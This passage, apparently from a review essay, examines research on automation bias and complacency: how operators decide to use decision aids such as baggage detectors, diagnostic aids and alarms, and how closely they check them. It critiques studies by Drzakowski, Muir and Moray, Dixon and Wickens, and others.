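Manzey and colleagues also measured how long students spent on each reading. Those who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent noticeably longer on the readings than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something didn't fit. Those who followed it went through the readings at their usual speed. The two groups had worked at the same pace before, so the students who made the error were not generally hastier.

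The researchers concluded that these students had probably kept checking, as they had been trained to, but stopped paying attention to what the checks showed. A student who noticed a conflict and deliberately sided with the aid would probably have slowed down to think about it. Still, a student might have noticed the conflict and deferred to the aid at once, which would take no extra time. Manzey and colleagues agreed that their data did not settle the matter.

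The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with 88 students. This time the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and the researchers asked what the student had looked at and how the readings were related. Students who had opened everything but could not report the contradiction had not taken it in, while those who could report it but followed the aid anyway had discounted it. The results suggested that commission errors can come from incomplete or inattentive checking, or from discounting the evidence.

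Students answered the questions within moments of the decision. Their answers are therefore better evidence than a later interview, but they still depended on memory. A student might notice a contradiction, dismiss it and be unable to describe it a minute later. Another might see the question and then work out what the readings must have been.

### Evidence that nobody has to look for

Pilots can also look at a display without taking in what it shows. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which pilots looked at the display of the automation's mode but still made errors about the mode.

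In a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail, which called for different responses. An aid showed where the ice was, and one version also recommended what to do. The aid helped pilots considerably when it was correct. When it was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, especially if it had recommended an action. Yet they could feel the aircraft behaving in a way that contradicted the aid. They didn't have to open a display or turn their heads to notice this, so a decision not to look can't explain why they followed the aid.

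In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues reported that radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) less accurately when a computer gave them wrong suggestions. Accuracy alone does not show whether the radiologists studied the images less or saw the signs and changed their minds.

A display that explains the aid's reasoning might make conflicts easier to notice. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* with 193 students and members of the public. On each of 120 missions, participants had up to a minute to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. An aid recommended one, and its advice was correct on either 65 or 90 percent of missions. For half the participants, the screen also showed which hazards the aid had taken into account and how much it had added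 or subtracted for each, so they could compare its working with the map.

The extra detail made decisions faster and more accurate overall, and it stopped people from rejecting too much good advice from the 65 percent aid. But people still accepted more of the wrong advice when it came from the 90 percent aid, even though they had to state on every mission whether the aid's information was accurate. The researchers measured choices and decision times, so people with the better aid may have barely looked at the explanation.

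### When deferring to the aid is reasonable

An operator who notices a conflict still has to decide whom to believe, and believing the aid is not always a mistake. Suppose there are only two possible answers. The aid is right with probability $a$, the operator's own reading of the evidence is right with probability $s$, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so

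$$P(\text{aid right, given that they disagree}) = \frac{a(1-s)}{a(1-s) + (1-a)s}.$$

When the aid and the operator disagree, the aid is more likely to be right if its accuracy, $a$, is greater than the operator's, $s$. If the aid is right 94 percent of the time and the operator 90 percent, the aid is right in about 64 percent of their disagreements. An operator who always defers to the aid will follow some wrong advice, but will be right more often than one who never does. An operator who can tell a clear reading from a doubtful one can do better than either.

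Manzey and colleagues' students were in a similar position. Before they had an aid, they had diagnosed about 84 percent of faults correctly, and the aid had then been right 18 times in a row. A student who noticed a contradiction therefore had some reason to doubt their own reading. The doubt was misplaced, since nearly everyone who worked without the aid diagnosed the fault correctly, but it isn't obvious that the student was biased. Skitka's students had less excuse, because the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right.

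Operators can make omission errors in the same way. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues drew on their study of breast screening, in which clinicians examine mammograms and decide whether to recall patients for further tests. A program marks areas that might be cancerous so that clinicians don't overlook them, but it isn't meant to judge whether they are cancer. The program reduced errors by some clinicians on some cases but increased errors by others, including clinicians who said they mistrusted it.

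Alberdi and colleagues describe three ways the program could cause a clinician to miss a cancer. The clinician might search the image less thoroughly. They might break the rules by cancelling a recall because the program had not marked the area. Or they might gradually start to need stronger signs before recalling a patient when the program gives no prompt, so that a moderately suspicious spot that once led to a recall no longer does.

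In the last two cases, the clinician looks at the right place and sees the right thing, but gives the absence of a mark more weight than the program's record of misses justifies. Some weight is reasonable, because a program that marks most cancers is less likely to leave a cancerous spot unmarked than a harmless one.

A clinician can search an image less thoroughly without trusting the program too much. A program that catches more cancers usually also marks more harmless spots, and clinicians like to work out why each mark is there. This takes time they could have spent on the rest of the image, so a clinician who distrusts the program and examines every mark carefully could miss a cancer.

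### Is attention the common cause?

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same process. In both, the operator gives less attention to the information needed to catch the aid's mistakes. Someone watching gauges looks at them less often, and someone receiving advice checks it against less evidence or thinks about the evidence less. The resulting error is an omission if the aid was silent and a commission if it gave wrong advice.

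Manzey and colleagues later described how such a habit could grow. Each correct diagnosis raises the operator's trust, and the operator then checks a little less. As long as the aid keeps working, checking less has no bad consequences, so the operator carries on. A failure lowers trust and increases checking. In their second experiment, a failure had a stronger effect than good experience.

The recorded checks support part of this account. Most people who followed the wrong diagnosis in Bahner and colleagues' experiment had skipped some of the necessary checks, and they had been checking less all along. People also checked less when checking took more work. In the 2012 experiment, students completed about 98 percent of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91 percent for the most complex, where they had to adjust the system and watch how it responded. Students whose aid would carry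 out the whole repair skipped these adjustments most often.

In the same experiments, the students in 2012 gradually opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening the essential ones at the same rate. This looks more like learning to check efficiently than a steady decline in attention.

Bahner and colleagues found no relationship between commission errors and omission errors. They could compare the two because their aid twice failed to raise an alarm before it gave its wrong diagnosis. People who followed the wrong diagnosis had watched the system just as closely between alarms as those who rejected it. If a general withdrawal of attention caused both kinds of error, the people who made commission errors should also have made more omission errors. With only 23 people in the experiment, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. But the result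 fits Bahner and colleagues' other finding, that experiencing missed alarms in training changed how people watched for faults and had no effect on how they checked diagnoses. People seem to judge separately how far they can rely on each thing an aid does, which we would not expect if they were complacent in general.

Checking more readings did not clearly protect people from omission errors either. Participants who caught the first fault the aid failed to announce had not opened significantly more readings beforehand than those who missed it.

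The students who opened everything and still followed the aid fit the 2010 account if "attention" includes thinking about what one sees. Manzey and colleagues' timing data give that reading some independent support. Without an independent measure, the explanation would be open to Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of circularity.

Lapses of attention cannot explain why a person who sees the contradiction and can describe it still sides with the aid, or why a clinician who studies a suspicious spot decides that it no longer justifies a recall. These people need a better idea of when the aid is likely to be wrong, and looking more often will not necessarily give it to them.

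Two decisions alone do not easily explain why the students who had opened every necessary reading still made errors. They used an aid that was usually right and opened the evidence needed to check it, so in a log, their actions would look like two good decisions followed by a bad outcome. Drzakowski's account can explain the students who barely glanced at the readings, because how closely to check is part of the decision to monitor, but not those who meant to check properly and failed to take in what they saw, or those who saw the conflict and misjudged it. An experimenter who counts every uncorrected error as a failure to monitor will therefore overestimate how often people decide not to check.

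## The 2005 baggage-screening experiment

Drzakowski's own experiment has this weakness because it measured monitoring by how often people overruled the aid. Drzakowski wanted to know which attitudes and traits influence the decision to use an aid and which influence the decision to monitor it. At a large Midwestern university, 253 students screened X-ray images of luggage for 20 minutes. They received course credit, and the top scorer in each condition won $50. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs US airport checkpoints, supplied X-ray images for the 120 suitcases.

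The students first answered questions about their personality and their attitudes to machines in general. They practised for one minute without the weapons detector, then rated their self-confidence and how much they wished the task were easier. Next they read about the detector, watched it scan bags for a minute, and rated their trust in it. After the 20 minutes they rated their trust again, as well as how much they liked the detector.

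### What she varied

About half the students had a detector that was right 85 percent of the time. It never broke down, gave the same answer if it scanned a bag twice, and displayed three successive messages about what it was doing. The other students had one that was right 65 percent of the time. It could give a different answer if it scanned a bag again, displayed only the message "scanning", and failed with an error message on about a quarter of bags. Because the detectors differed in all these ways at once, the experiment can't show which differences affected trust.

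To change the students' self-confidence, Drzakowski gave them false scores for the practice minute. She told some that they had got 90 percent of the bags right and others 45 percent. To change how much they liked the detector, she called it "your automated assistant" in some instructions and the "Automatic Weapon Detector" in others. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass had found that people like a computer more when it is labeled a teammate.

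The false scores worked moderately well. Students given the high score rated their confidence at 3.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.20 for the others. The friendlier name did not significantly affect liking, so any link between liking and behaviour in this experiment is only a correlation.

The thesis's table for trust appears to show the opposite of what she intended, with an average of 2.73 in the "high trust" condition and 3.08 in the "low trust" one. The labels are probably swapped, since the same table shows a positive correlation between condition and trust, she treats the manipulation as a success in the text, and the matching table for self-confidence lists the low condition first. Her main results do not depend on the labels, because she compared behaviour with the trust each student reported, regardless of which detector they had.

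### Too little use to study monitoring

Drzakowski measured use as the share of bags for which a student switched the detector on before deciding. She measured monitoring by total disagreements, the share of bags on which the student went against the detector, and by correct disagreements, the share of the detector's wrong answers that the student overruled. The second share is the rate $d$ in the earlier calculation of what monitoring adds.

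The students did not vary enough in both decisions, although pilot tests had suggested they would. Eighteen never switched the detector on, and the thesis's averages imply that students with a choice used it on only about 16 percent of bags. At that rate, even a student who screened all 120 suitcases would have used it about 19 times and seen roughly three wrong answers from the better detector or seven from the poorer one. That is too few to tell whether the student was monitoring it carefully.

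She therefore changed the procedure partway through, so that for about half the sample the detector came on automatically with every image. She analysed use of the detector among the 129 students who had a choice, and monitoring among the other 124. The two groups did not differ significantly in personality, initial trust or self-confidence.

Requiring one group to use the detector made it possible to study monitoring, but no student provided useful data on both the decision to use the detector and the decision to monitor it. If the compulsory group resembled the optional one, most of its data came from bags on which the students would have left the detector off. People who choose an aid might monitor it quite differently from people who are required to use it.

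### What predicted use

The table gives the main results. The figures for trust and self-confidence are standardized regression coefficients, which show how many standard deviations the behaviour changes when one rating rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same. The remaining figures are correlations. An asterisk marks results that would be unlikely to arise by chance if there were no relationship.

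| Rating or trait | Use (129 students with a choice) | Correct disagreements (124 students without one) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the task | 0.32* | −0.15 |
| Trust after the task | 0.39* | −0.36* |
| Self-confidence | −0.11 | 0.01 |
| Liking, after the task | 0.61* | −0.38* |
| Wish to save effort | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Extraversion | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The link between initial trust and use of the detector is the best-supported result in the thesis. Students rated their trust before the main task, so their use of the detector during the task cannot have affected those ratings. The 30 students who used the detector most had an average initial trust rating of 3.18, compared with 2.57 for the 30 who used it least. But initial trust accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in use.

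Self-confidence was the surprise, because Lee and Moray had found that operators weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves. Drzakowski tested this by asking whether self-confidence changed the effect of trust, and found no significant sign that it did. However, the rule does not predict such an interaction. If use depends on trust minus self-confidence, then

$$U = b(T - S) + c = bT - bS + c,$$

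so a point of trust adds the same amount to use whatever the operator's self-confidence. The rule predicts instead that self-confidence will lower use by as much as trust raises it.

The coefficient for self-confidence, −0.11, has the sign that Lee and Moray's rule predicts, but it is small. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.28 to 0.06. Self-confidence varied less among these students than trust did, so weighting the two equally would produce a coefficient of about −0.27, which is just inside the interval. The experiment gives the rule little support but doesn't exclude it.

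The effect of the false practice scores may also have worn off quickly, because the program told students after every bag whether they had been right. Drzakowski checked for this by comparing the two halves of the task. Self-confidence was only weakly related to use in both the first half (−0.09) and the second (−0.05), so if the effect faded, it did so almost immediately.

She thought that 20 minutes might be too short for conscientiousness or extraversion to matter. The questions about the wish to save effort may instead have measured how hard students found the task. They included "I wish this task had been easier", and students with less self-confidence scored higher on them (a correlation of −0.44). The detector did not save much effort anyway, since students who had it on for every bag reported about the same workload as those who could leave it off.

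### What disagreement measures

Students may have caught fewer of the detector's errors on the hard images because the weapons were harder to see, so the monitoring results don't necessarily show that people who trust an aid check it less. The easy images held two to four items, with any weapon in plain view, while the hard ones held five to nine, with weapons partly hidden or turned at awkward angles. A student could study an image closely, see nothing wrong and agree with the detector.

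Students can also score well on this measure while ignoring the detector. The screener in the earlier calculation, who always followed their own judgement, would disagree with the better detector on 32.5 percent of bags and with the poorer one on 42.5 percent.

The detector's accuracy may partly explain the strongest result on monitoring, a coefficient of −0.54 between trust after the task and total disagreements. A poor detector gives people more wrong answers to disagree with and less reason to trust it, so the two measures would move in opposite directions even if trust had no influence on what people did. Correct disagreements are less affected by this problem because they include only cases where the detector was wrong.

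Students who corrected more of the detector's errors earned more points with the poorer detector but slightly fewer with the better one. Drzakowski suggested that some of the better detectors might by chance have made more errors than usual, and so needed more correcting. A simpler explanation, based on the earlier calculation, is that students with a better detector have more right answers to overturn by mistake.

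These students had no other task, so the experiment also provides little evidence about people who must take time away from other work to check an aid. Drzakowski acknowledged this limit when discussing why a general tendency toward complacency had not predicted monitoring.

The thesis abstract reports "positive and significant effects" of trust and liking on both use and monitoring, but the relationships with monitoring were negative. The conclusion gives the correct direction, that people with more trust or liking monitored less, though this still assumes that people who disagreed less had looked less.

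### Ratings made after the task

The students rated their trust again after seeing the detector at work and receiving feedback on every bag they had judged. A student who noticed many of its mistakes would overrule it more often and finish with less trust in it. The two trust ratings correlated at 0.52 in the optional group but only 0.35 in the compulsory group, who had seen much more of the detector and had more reason to change their minds.

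The second questionnaire also included questions about behaviour. One item read "I sometimes avoid using the AWD because it is unpredictable", where AWD stands for the detector. A student who rarely used the detector might agree and so get a lower trust score. Part of the link between later trust and use may therefore come from the questions about behaviour.

Liking correlates most strongly with use, but it has much the same problem. One of its five items asked whether students were glad to have had the option of using the detector, and those who had found it worth switching on would naturally say yes.

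Drzakowski argued that liking the detector led students to use it, not the reverse. She reasoned that if use led to liking, it should have raised liking more among students with the better version, and it did not. But people could enjoy having help whichever version they had. Her own comparison of the compulsory and optional groups supports the opposite view. The compulsory group liked the detector more, and she thought this was probably because they had used it more. Their liking cannot have caused their use, because they had no choice about it. This evidence is only suggestive, because she added the compulsory condition later and did not assign students to the two groups at random.

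It is also doubtful that she measured two separate attitudes. Liking and later trust had a correlation of 0.74, and when she put both into the same analysis, trust no longer predicted use. Students may have had one general opinion of the detector and expressed it on both questionnaires.

Students who liked the detector less overruled more of its errors. This is evidence against Drzakowski's suggestion, in her discussion, that people who dislike a compulsory system may avoid monitoring it.

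### Trust and the two decisions

Initial trust predicted use but did not significantly predict monitoring. The simple correlations were 0.30 with use and −0.14 with correct disagreements. If trust mattered equally to both decisions, groups of this size would still produce a gap that large about one time in five. The experiment therefore does not show that trust matters more to the decision to use an aid than to the decision to monitor it.

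Drzakowski's further modelling suggested that the psychological processes behind the two decisions might be closely related. She warned that she had adjusted the models after seeing the data, so they might partly reflect chance, and recommended testing the idea again.

### From the thesis to later studies

Stephanie Merritt, a psychologist at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, probably wrote the thesis under an earlier name. Her *Curriculum Vita* (2020) lists a 2005 master's degree in psychology and a 2007 doctorate, both from Michigan State.

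*Not All Trust Is Created Equal*, by Merritt and Ilgen (2008), kept the X-ray task and focused on the decision to use the aid. It separates dispositional trust, which people bring to a machine they have not used, from history-based trust, which they develop through experience with it. The thesis's results fit this distinction. Students with more favourable attitudes to machines in general trusted the detector more before the task (a correlation of 0.23) but not after it. If the two kinds of trust differ, the thesis's first and second ratings measure different things, and we should not expect them to predict behaviour equally well.

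A later dissertation that Merritt supervised, Shirase's *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation* (2026), also found that people's general propensity to trust machines strongly predicted their initial trust in an X-ray screening aid. Shirase induced emotions such as happiness, anger and fear in participants, but found no significant relationship between emotions and either trust or reliance. This does not support the idea that feelings drive use, although being in a good mood is different from liking a particular machine.

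Liking did have some effect when people had two advisers to choose between. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had participants judge X-ray images with advice given at the same time by an automated aid and by what they believed was another person. Many participants made little use of either. Among the rest, those who liked the machine more than the person increased their reliance on the machine during the first half of the task. Later in the task, neither relative liking nor relative trust predicted reliance. Perhaps people go by their feelings until they know more about the advisers.

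Merritt, Shirase and Foster (2019), in *Assessment of vigilance performance and/or Reliance on Automated Decision Aids*, also published a set of 150 X-ray images whose difficulty they had measured with 990 adults. Other researchers can use these images to check whether one group of screeners misses more weapons simply because its bags are harder to screen.

### Measuring a tendency toward complacency

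The thesis's measure of general attitudes was the complacency-potential rating scale, a questionnaire that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published in 1993. They wanted to identify people prone to complacency with any automated system. Respondents say how far they agree with a series of statements, one of which is that they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller.

The scale had problems from the start. Its creators began with 100 items, cut them to 16 and published only 12. They used answers from just 139 people to divide the items into four groups, called confidence, reliance, trust and safety. The groupings are hard to follow. A statement about using a video recorder's timer counted toward safety, while one about cash machines protecting accounts from dishonest people counted toward reliance.

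Drzakowski could not reproduce the four groups of items. She calculated coefficient alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of items; researchers usually want at least 0.70. The alphas for the four groups were 0.55, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.08. Keeping only the seven items that fitted together best raised alpha for the whole scale to just 0.64. The scale did not predict monitoring, perhaps because it measured the tendency badly or because the tendency has no effect.

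In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) returned to the scale 14 years after the thesis. They surveyed 475 online workers and again found that the old items did not fall into the four groups. The items did not work well as a single scale either. Some, such as the one on library card catalogues, were also badly out of date by then.

Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new statements about automation in general. Many describe a busy person, because earlier research had found complacency mainly among people with other work to do. They used half the sample to look for groups of statements that each person tended to answer similarly, and the other half to check the result. They found two groups of five, which closely match the two decisions in the thesis.

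One group, Alleviating Workload, covers handing tasks to automation, with statements such as "Automation should be used to ease people's workload." The other, Monitoring, covers whether automation needs watching. The correlation between the two was only 0.14. Evidently, many people who are willing to delegate a task to a machine still think somebody should monitor it.

The new scales may also help explain why the old one failed to predict monitoring in the thesis. The old scale correlated at 0.54 with Alleviating Workload but only 0.05 with Monitoring, so it mostly measured attitudes relevant to using automation rather than monitoring it. But it had not clearly predicted use in the thesis either (the correlation was 0.12).

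Merritt and colleagues then asked people to imagine being very busy in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car, and to say how often they would monitor the automation. Those who considered monitoring unnecessary said they would do less of it (correlation −0.38). Attitudes to delegating work were almost unrelated to their answers (−0.07). One passage of the article reports the first result in the opposite direction, but the wording of the items supports the direction given here.

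Merritt and colleagues concluded that starting to use an aid and checking it while it runs are "empirically distinct". Their evidence is about attitudes. Someone who agrees that "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time" is unlikely to say a few minutes later that they would monitor constantly, so the two sets of questions partly repeat each other. The researchers acknowledged that people might behave differently in real situations and recommended eye-tracking studies. They also suggested that Alleviating Workload might predict whether people switch an aid on, but they could not test this because the automation was already running in all their imagined situations.

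## Whether the two decisions are really separate

Merritt and colleagues found that attitudes to using automation are separate from attitudes to monitoring it, but the claim that operators make two separate decisions can mean three things.

The claim that the two decisions are separate can be about logic, meaning that an operator can get either decision right while getting the other wrong. It can be about causes, meaning that the factors that lead people to use an aid differ from those that lead them to check it. It can also be about experience, meaning that operators face two choices and know they are making them.

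Two decisions can be separate even if they have the same cause, or if a person makes one of them without experiencing a choice. For example, a rise in the price of gas may lead a household both to buy a smaller boiler and to turn down the thermostat. People who have never thought about their thermostat have also, in effect, settled on a temperature.

### When using an aid depends on a plan to check it

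The easiest claim to defend is that the two decisions are logically separate. A screener can switch on a good detector and check it badly, or carefully check a detector that should have stayed off. The decisions are harder to separate in practice, because some operators use an aid only because they intend to check it, so they cannot make the two decisions one at a time.

Let $V_0$ be the value of working without the aid, and $V(m)$ the value of using it under a monitoring plan $m$, such as "accept everything" or "check every answer". The operator should use the aid if

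$$\max_m V(m) > V_0.$$

The operator has to work out how best to monitor the aid before deciding whether to switch it on. In the earlier baggage calculation, a screener working alone scored 23.75 points a bag. With the detector that was right 65 percent of the time, the screener scored 31.1 by checking it carefully but only 14.25 by accepting every answer.

People don't always carry out their plans. If the screener ends up checking only a share $x$ of the bags, the poor detector is worth using when

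$$14.25 + 16.9x > 23.75, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x > 0.56.$$

A screener who means to check every bag but checks only half would have done better to leave the detector off. We could call this a good decision to use the detector followed by poor monitoring, or a bad decision by someone who should have known their own habits. Both descriptions fit the same 20 minutes of work. This problem doesn't arise with the detector that was right 85 percent of the time, because using it beats working alone even if the screener never checks it.

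The two decisions are still distinct, but an employer who judges them separately could penalize a screener for using a poor detector, even if the screener was checking it very well.

### One attitude with two effects

The best-known evidence that the two decisions share a cause is in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996). Participants ran a simulated milk pasteurization plant and could switch one pump between manual and automatic control. John Lee and Neville Moray later modelled their juice plant on this one, but published their results first.

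In the first of two experiments, participants strongly preferred to run the pump by hand. That made it hard to study either decision, because people who rarely use automation have little occasion to monitor it. For the second experiment, as Drzakowski explains, Muir and Moray imposed a small penalty on manual control. They wanted it large enough to make automatic control attractive when it worked properly, but small enough that participants would still take over from a faulty pump.

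With the penalty in place, trust in the automation correlated at 0.71 with the time participants spent in automatic mode. Participants also checked the automatic pump more often when its fault rate was higher, and Muir and Moray reported that monitoring decreased as trust increased. The simplest explanation is that operators who trust the pump use it more and check it less. We would expect this if using an aid and leaving it unchecked were two degrees of the same choice to rely on the machine.

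The figure of 0.71 owes something to the penalty, however. Suppose that trust ratings are spread evenly over a scale and that operators switch to automatic control whenever their trust passes a fixed threshold. If a share $p$ of the ratings lies above the threshold, the correlation between trust and use is

$$r = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

$r$ is 0.87 when half the ratings pass the threshold and 0.52 when only one in ten does, even though trust completely determines the choice in both cases. A penalty on manual control lowers the threshold, which brings more people to the point where a small difference in trust changes what they do. The correlation therefore partly reflects how well Muir and Moray set the penalty.

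Trust and monitoring could also be linked because people have reason both to distrust a faulty pump and to check it, even if neither trust nor checking affects the other. If, say, the fault rate correlated at −0.8 with trust and 0.6 with checking, trust and checking would correlate at −0.48 even if trust had no influence on where people looked. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to change people's trust without changing the pump's behaviour.

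Part of the link might be a matter of definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* raises the question of whether someone who monitors another person beyond some threshold trusts them at all. If not, "people who trust an aid check it less" is true by definition. Muir and Moray avoided some of this problem by asking participants to rate their trust, but participants who think of trust this way might have based their ratings on how often they had checked the pump.

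According to Drzakowski, Lee and Moray expected trust and use to rise together in their 1992 experiment, as they had in the milk plant, but found that participants used the automation more as their trust in it fell. They pointed out that most participants were running the pump by hand when the faults began. Since things were going wrong under manual control, these participants had a reason to try the automation, whatever they thought of it.

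Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) reviewed this research in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* and concluded that the same level of trust can lead to different behaviours. They cite people who reported high trust but chose manual control, and people who reported low trust but over-relied on a poor machine because they were busy. If trust predicts each decision only loosely, it can't be the single cause of both.

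The two decisions could share a cause and still be separate. To show that their causes differ, researchers need to find something that changes use without changing monitoring, or the reverse. Drzakowski found that initial trust predicted use but did not significantly predict monitoring, which fits this pattern, but the difference between the two relationships was small enough to be due to chance.

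### What failed to replicate

FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II*, in a 2021 article by Lee and colleagues, and records it as a failure. That failure did not overturn the link between trust, use and monitoring.

Jieun Lee's 2020 doctoral thesis at the University of Tsukuba, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, appears to describe the same experiment. (She is not the John Lee of the juice plant study.) Twelve male students ran a reprogrammed version of the milk plant, with faults in the pump's controls, in its display or in both.

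The finding that Jieun Lee's experiment did not reproduce concerns how trust develops. Muir borrowed a theory about couples in which trust begins with predictability (the partner behaves consistently), then depends on dependability (the partner can be counted on), and finally on faith that the partner will also behave well in new situations. The 1996 experiments suggested that trust in a machine develops in the opposite order, with faith first. In Lee's experiment, dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at all four points she examined, from the students' first use of the automatic pump to a session near the end. This matters to theories of trust, but it doesn't directly affect whether using and monitoring are separate decisions.

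Trust still correlated with use (r = 0.31), accounting for about a tenth of the variation in use, compared with half in Muir and Moray's second experiment. Jieun Lee did not measure monitoring.

Even the 0.31 is less reliable than it looks. Three students failed to keep the plant running, so the analysis covers nine people. Each gave 36 ratings, and the significance test treats all 324 as independent observations. Three students used only manual control and three used only automatic control, so two-thirds of the nine never switched modes, however their trust rose or fell. The average share of time in automatic mode stayed between 60 and 68 percent in all nine combinations of faults.

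Jieun Lee's students also spent much more of their time in automatic mode, about 64 percent, compared with the 11.67 percent she reports for the original participants. That low figure fits Muir and Moray's first experiment, in which manual control carried no penalty, and her account of her own procedure mentions none. She appears to have repeated the first experiment, but the correlation of 0.71 comes from the second.

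In interviews, her students said they chose the automatic pump because they found the task hard and expected it to score better. She also suggests that people had become much more used to automation since the 1980s. Either explanation would make trust less important in deciding to use the automatic pump, because someone who is bad at running the pump by hand has a good reason to use automation even if they doubt it.

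The replication therefore leaves the finding about monitoring as it was in 1996. It weakly supports a link between trust and use, and shows how much the strength of that link depends on how attractive the alternative is.

### Alarms and silence

Research on alarms offers better evidence that people can rely on a machine in more than one way. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, in his narrow sense, is not acting when it is silent.

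Compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance on the share of silences during which nothing is wrong. In the pressure-vessel example near the start, only 9 percent of alarms were true, but a fault was present in only one of nearly 99,000 silent checks. The operator therefore has good reason to doubt any particular alarm but almost none to doubt the silence. An operator who trusted both equally would trust the alarms too much, the silence too little, or both.

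If people responded as they should, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and missed faults would reduce only reliance. Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested this with pilots who flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched gauges with the help of an alarm. Missed faults affected only reliance. False alarms clearly affected compliance and seemed to affect reliance too, though the experiment was not sensitive enough to confirm this.

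*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes a more sensitive test. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge showed a fault, meaning a value outside a permitted range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. For a third group, the alarm caught all 40 faults but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without one. For the last group, it gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults. The researchers told participants which kind of mistake to expect.

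Missed faults had no visible effect on compliance. People whose alarm missed some faults responded in 0.37 seconds on average when it sounded, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). People whose alarm gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real fault, which suggests they were reading the gauge first. They complied with about a third of the false alarms.

In the group with false alarms, a silent alarm always meant that the gauge was fine, so participants could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded and concentrated on the joystick. Surprisingly, their tracking was poor even before any alarm had sounded. Their average error was 243, compared with 182 in the group with missed faults, 98 in the group with a perfect alarm and 131 in the group with no alarm. Apparently they were checking the gauge unnecessarily. An earlier drone study with eye tracking,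 *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, similarly found that pilots whose alarm gave many false alerts looked more at the raw readings and less at their other tasks.

This may not mean that people distrusted the silence. In the group with false alarms, 40 of the 72 alarms (56 percent) were true. Someone who expects to judge such an alarm might glance at the gauge beforehand to be ready. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation, but noted that these participants were slower, not faster, to decide when the alarm came. They also suggested that so many alarms might have been distracting, or that false alarms are so conspicuous and irritating that they lower people's opinion of the whole system.

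Muir and Moray's milk plant study supports that last possibility. Distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate component. An alarm's sound and its silence come from the same device, so we might expect distrust of one to spread to the other.

### Could a single level of trust explain it?

A single kind of trust could produce this asymmetry, even though it looks like evidence of two. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator has one trust score out of ten. They act on alarms at once if the score is above 3, but leave the gauge unwatched while the alarm is silent only if it is above 7. Missed faults lower the score to 5, so the operator starts watching the gauge but still acts on alarms at once. False alarms are more annoying and lower it to 2, so the operator watches the gauge and also stops acting on alarms at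 once. Missed faults have then reduced only reliance, while false alarms have reduced both reliance and compliance, as in the experiment. Dixon and colleagues acknowledged that, for this reason, their result could not rule out a single process.

To rule out the possibility that a single score explains both decisions, the researchers would need a result that one score could not produce. One such result is a crossover, in which one group complies less than another when the alarm sounds but relies on it more when it is silent. Their own data contain a hint of one. When the alarm was right, the false-alarm group agreed with it less often than the missed-fault group when it sounded (93 percent compared with 100 percent) but more often when it was silent (92 percent compared with 82 percent).

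The hint is weak, because the difference while the alarm is silent is borderline and may have little to do with trust. People whose alarm misses most faults have to read a difficult gauge for themselves, and some will report a fault because they misread it. Tracking error, Dixon and colleagues' main measure of reliance, differed between these two groups in the opposite direction, but not significantly.

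In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tried to make the mistakes equally noticeable. They asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red cue indicated a threat or a green cue indicated none, so "no threat" was as visible as an alarm. After each trial, the computer told the students whether they had been right.

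Wiczorek and colleagues measured how much each cue shifted the student's readiness to report a threat. In signal detection theory this readiness is

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,],$$

where $H$ is the share of threats the student reports, $F$ is the share of harmless images they wrongly report, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A lower $c$ means that the student reports threats more readily. Compliance is the fall in $c$ after a red cue, compared with images that had no cue, and reliance is the rise in $c$ after a green one. If a student reports 69 percent of threats and 31 percent of harmless images without a cue, $c$ is zero. If those figures rise to 84 and 50 percent after a red cue, $c$ is −0.5 and compliance is 0.5.

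Students complied with red cues to much the same degree whether the green cues were right 75 or 95 percent of the time. But they relied on green cues only when the red cues were accurate. When red cues were right 75 percent of the time, students made no detectable use of the green cues, even though the green cues were right 90 percent of the time and the red cues' errors had no bearing on them.

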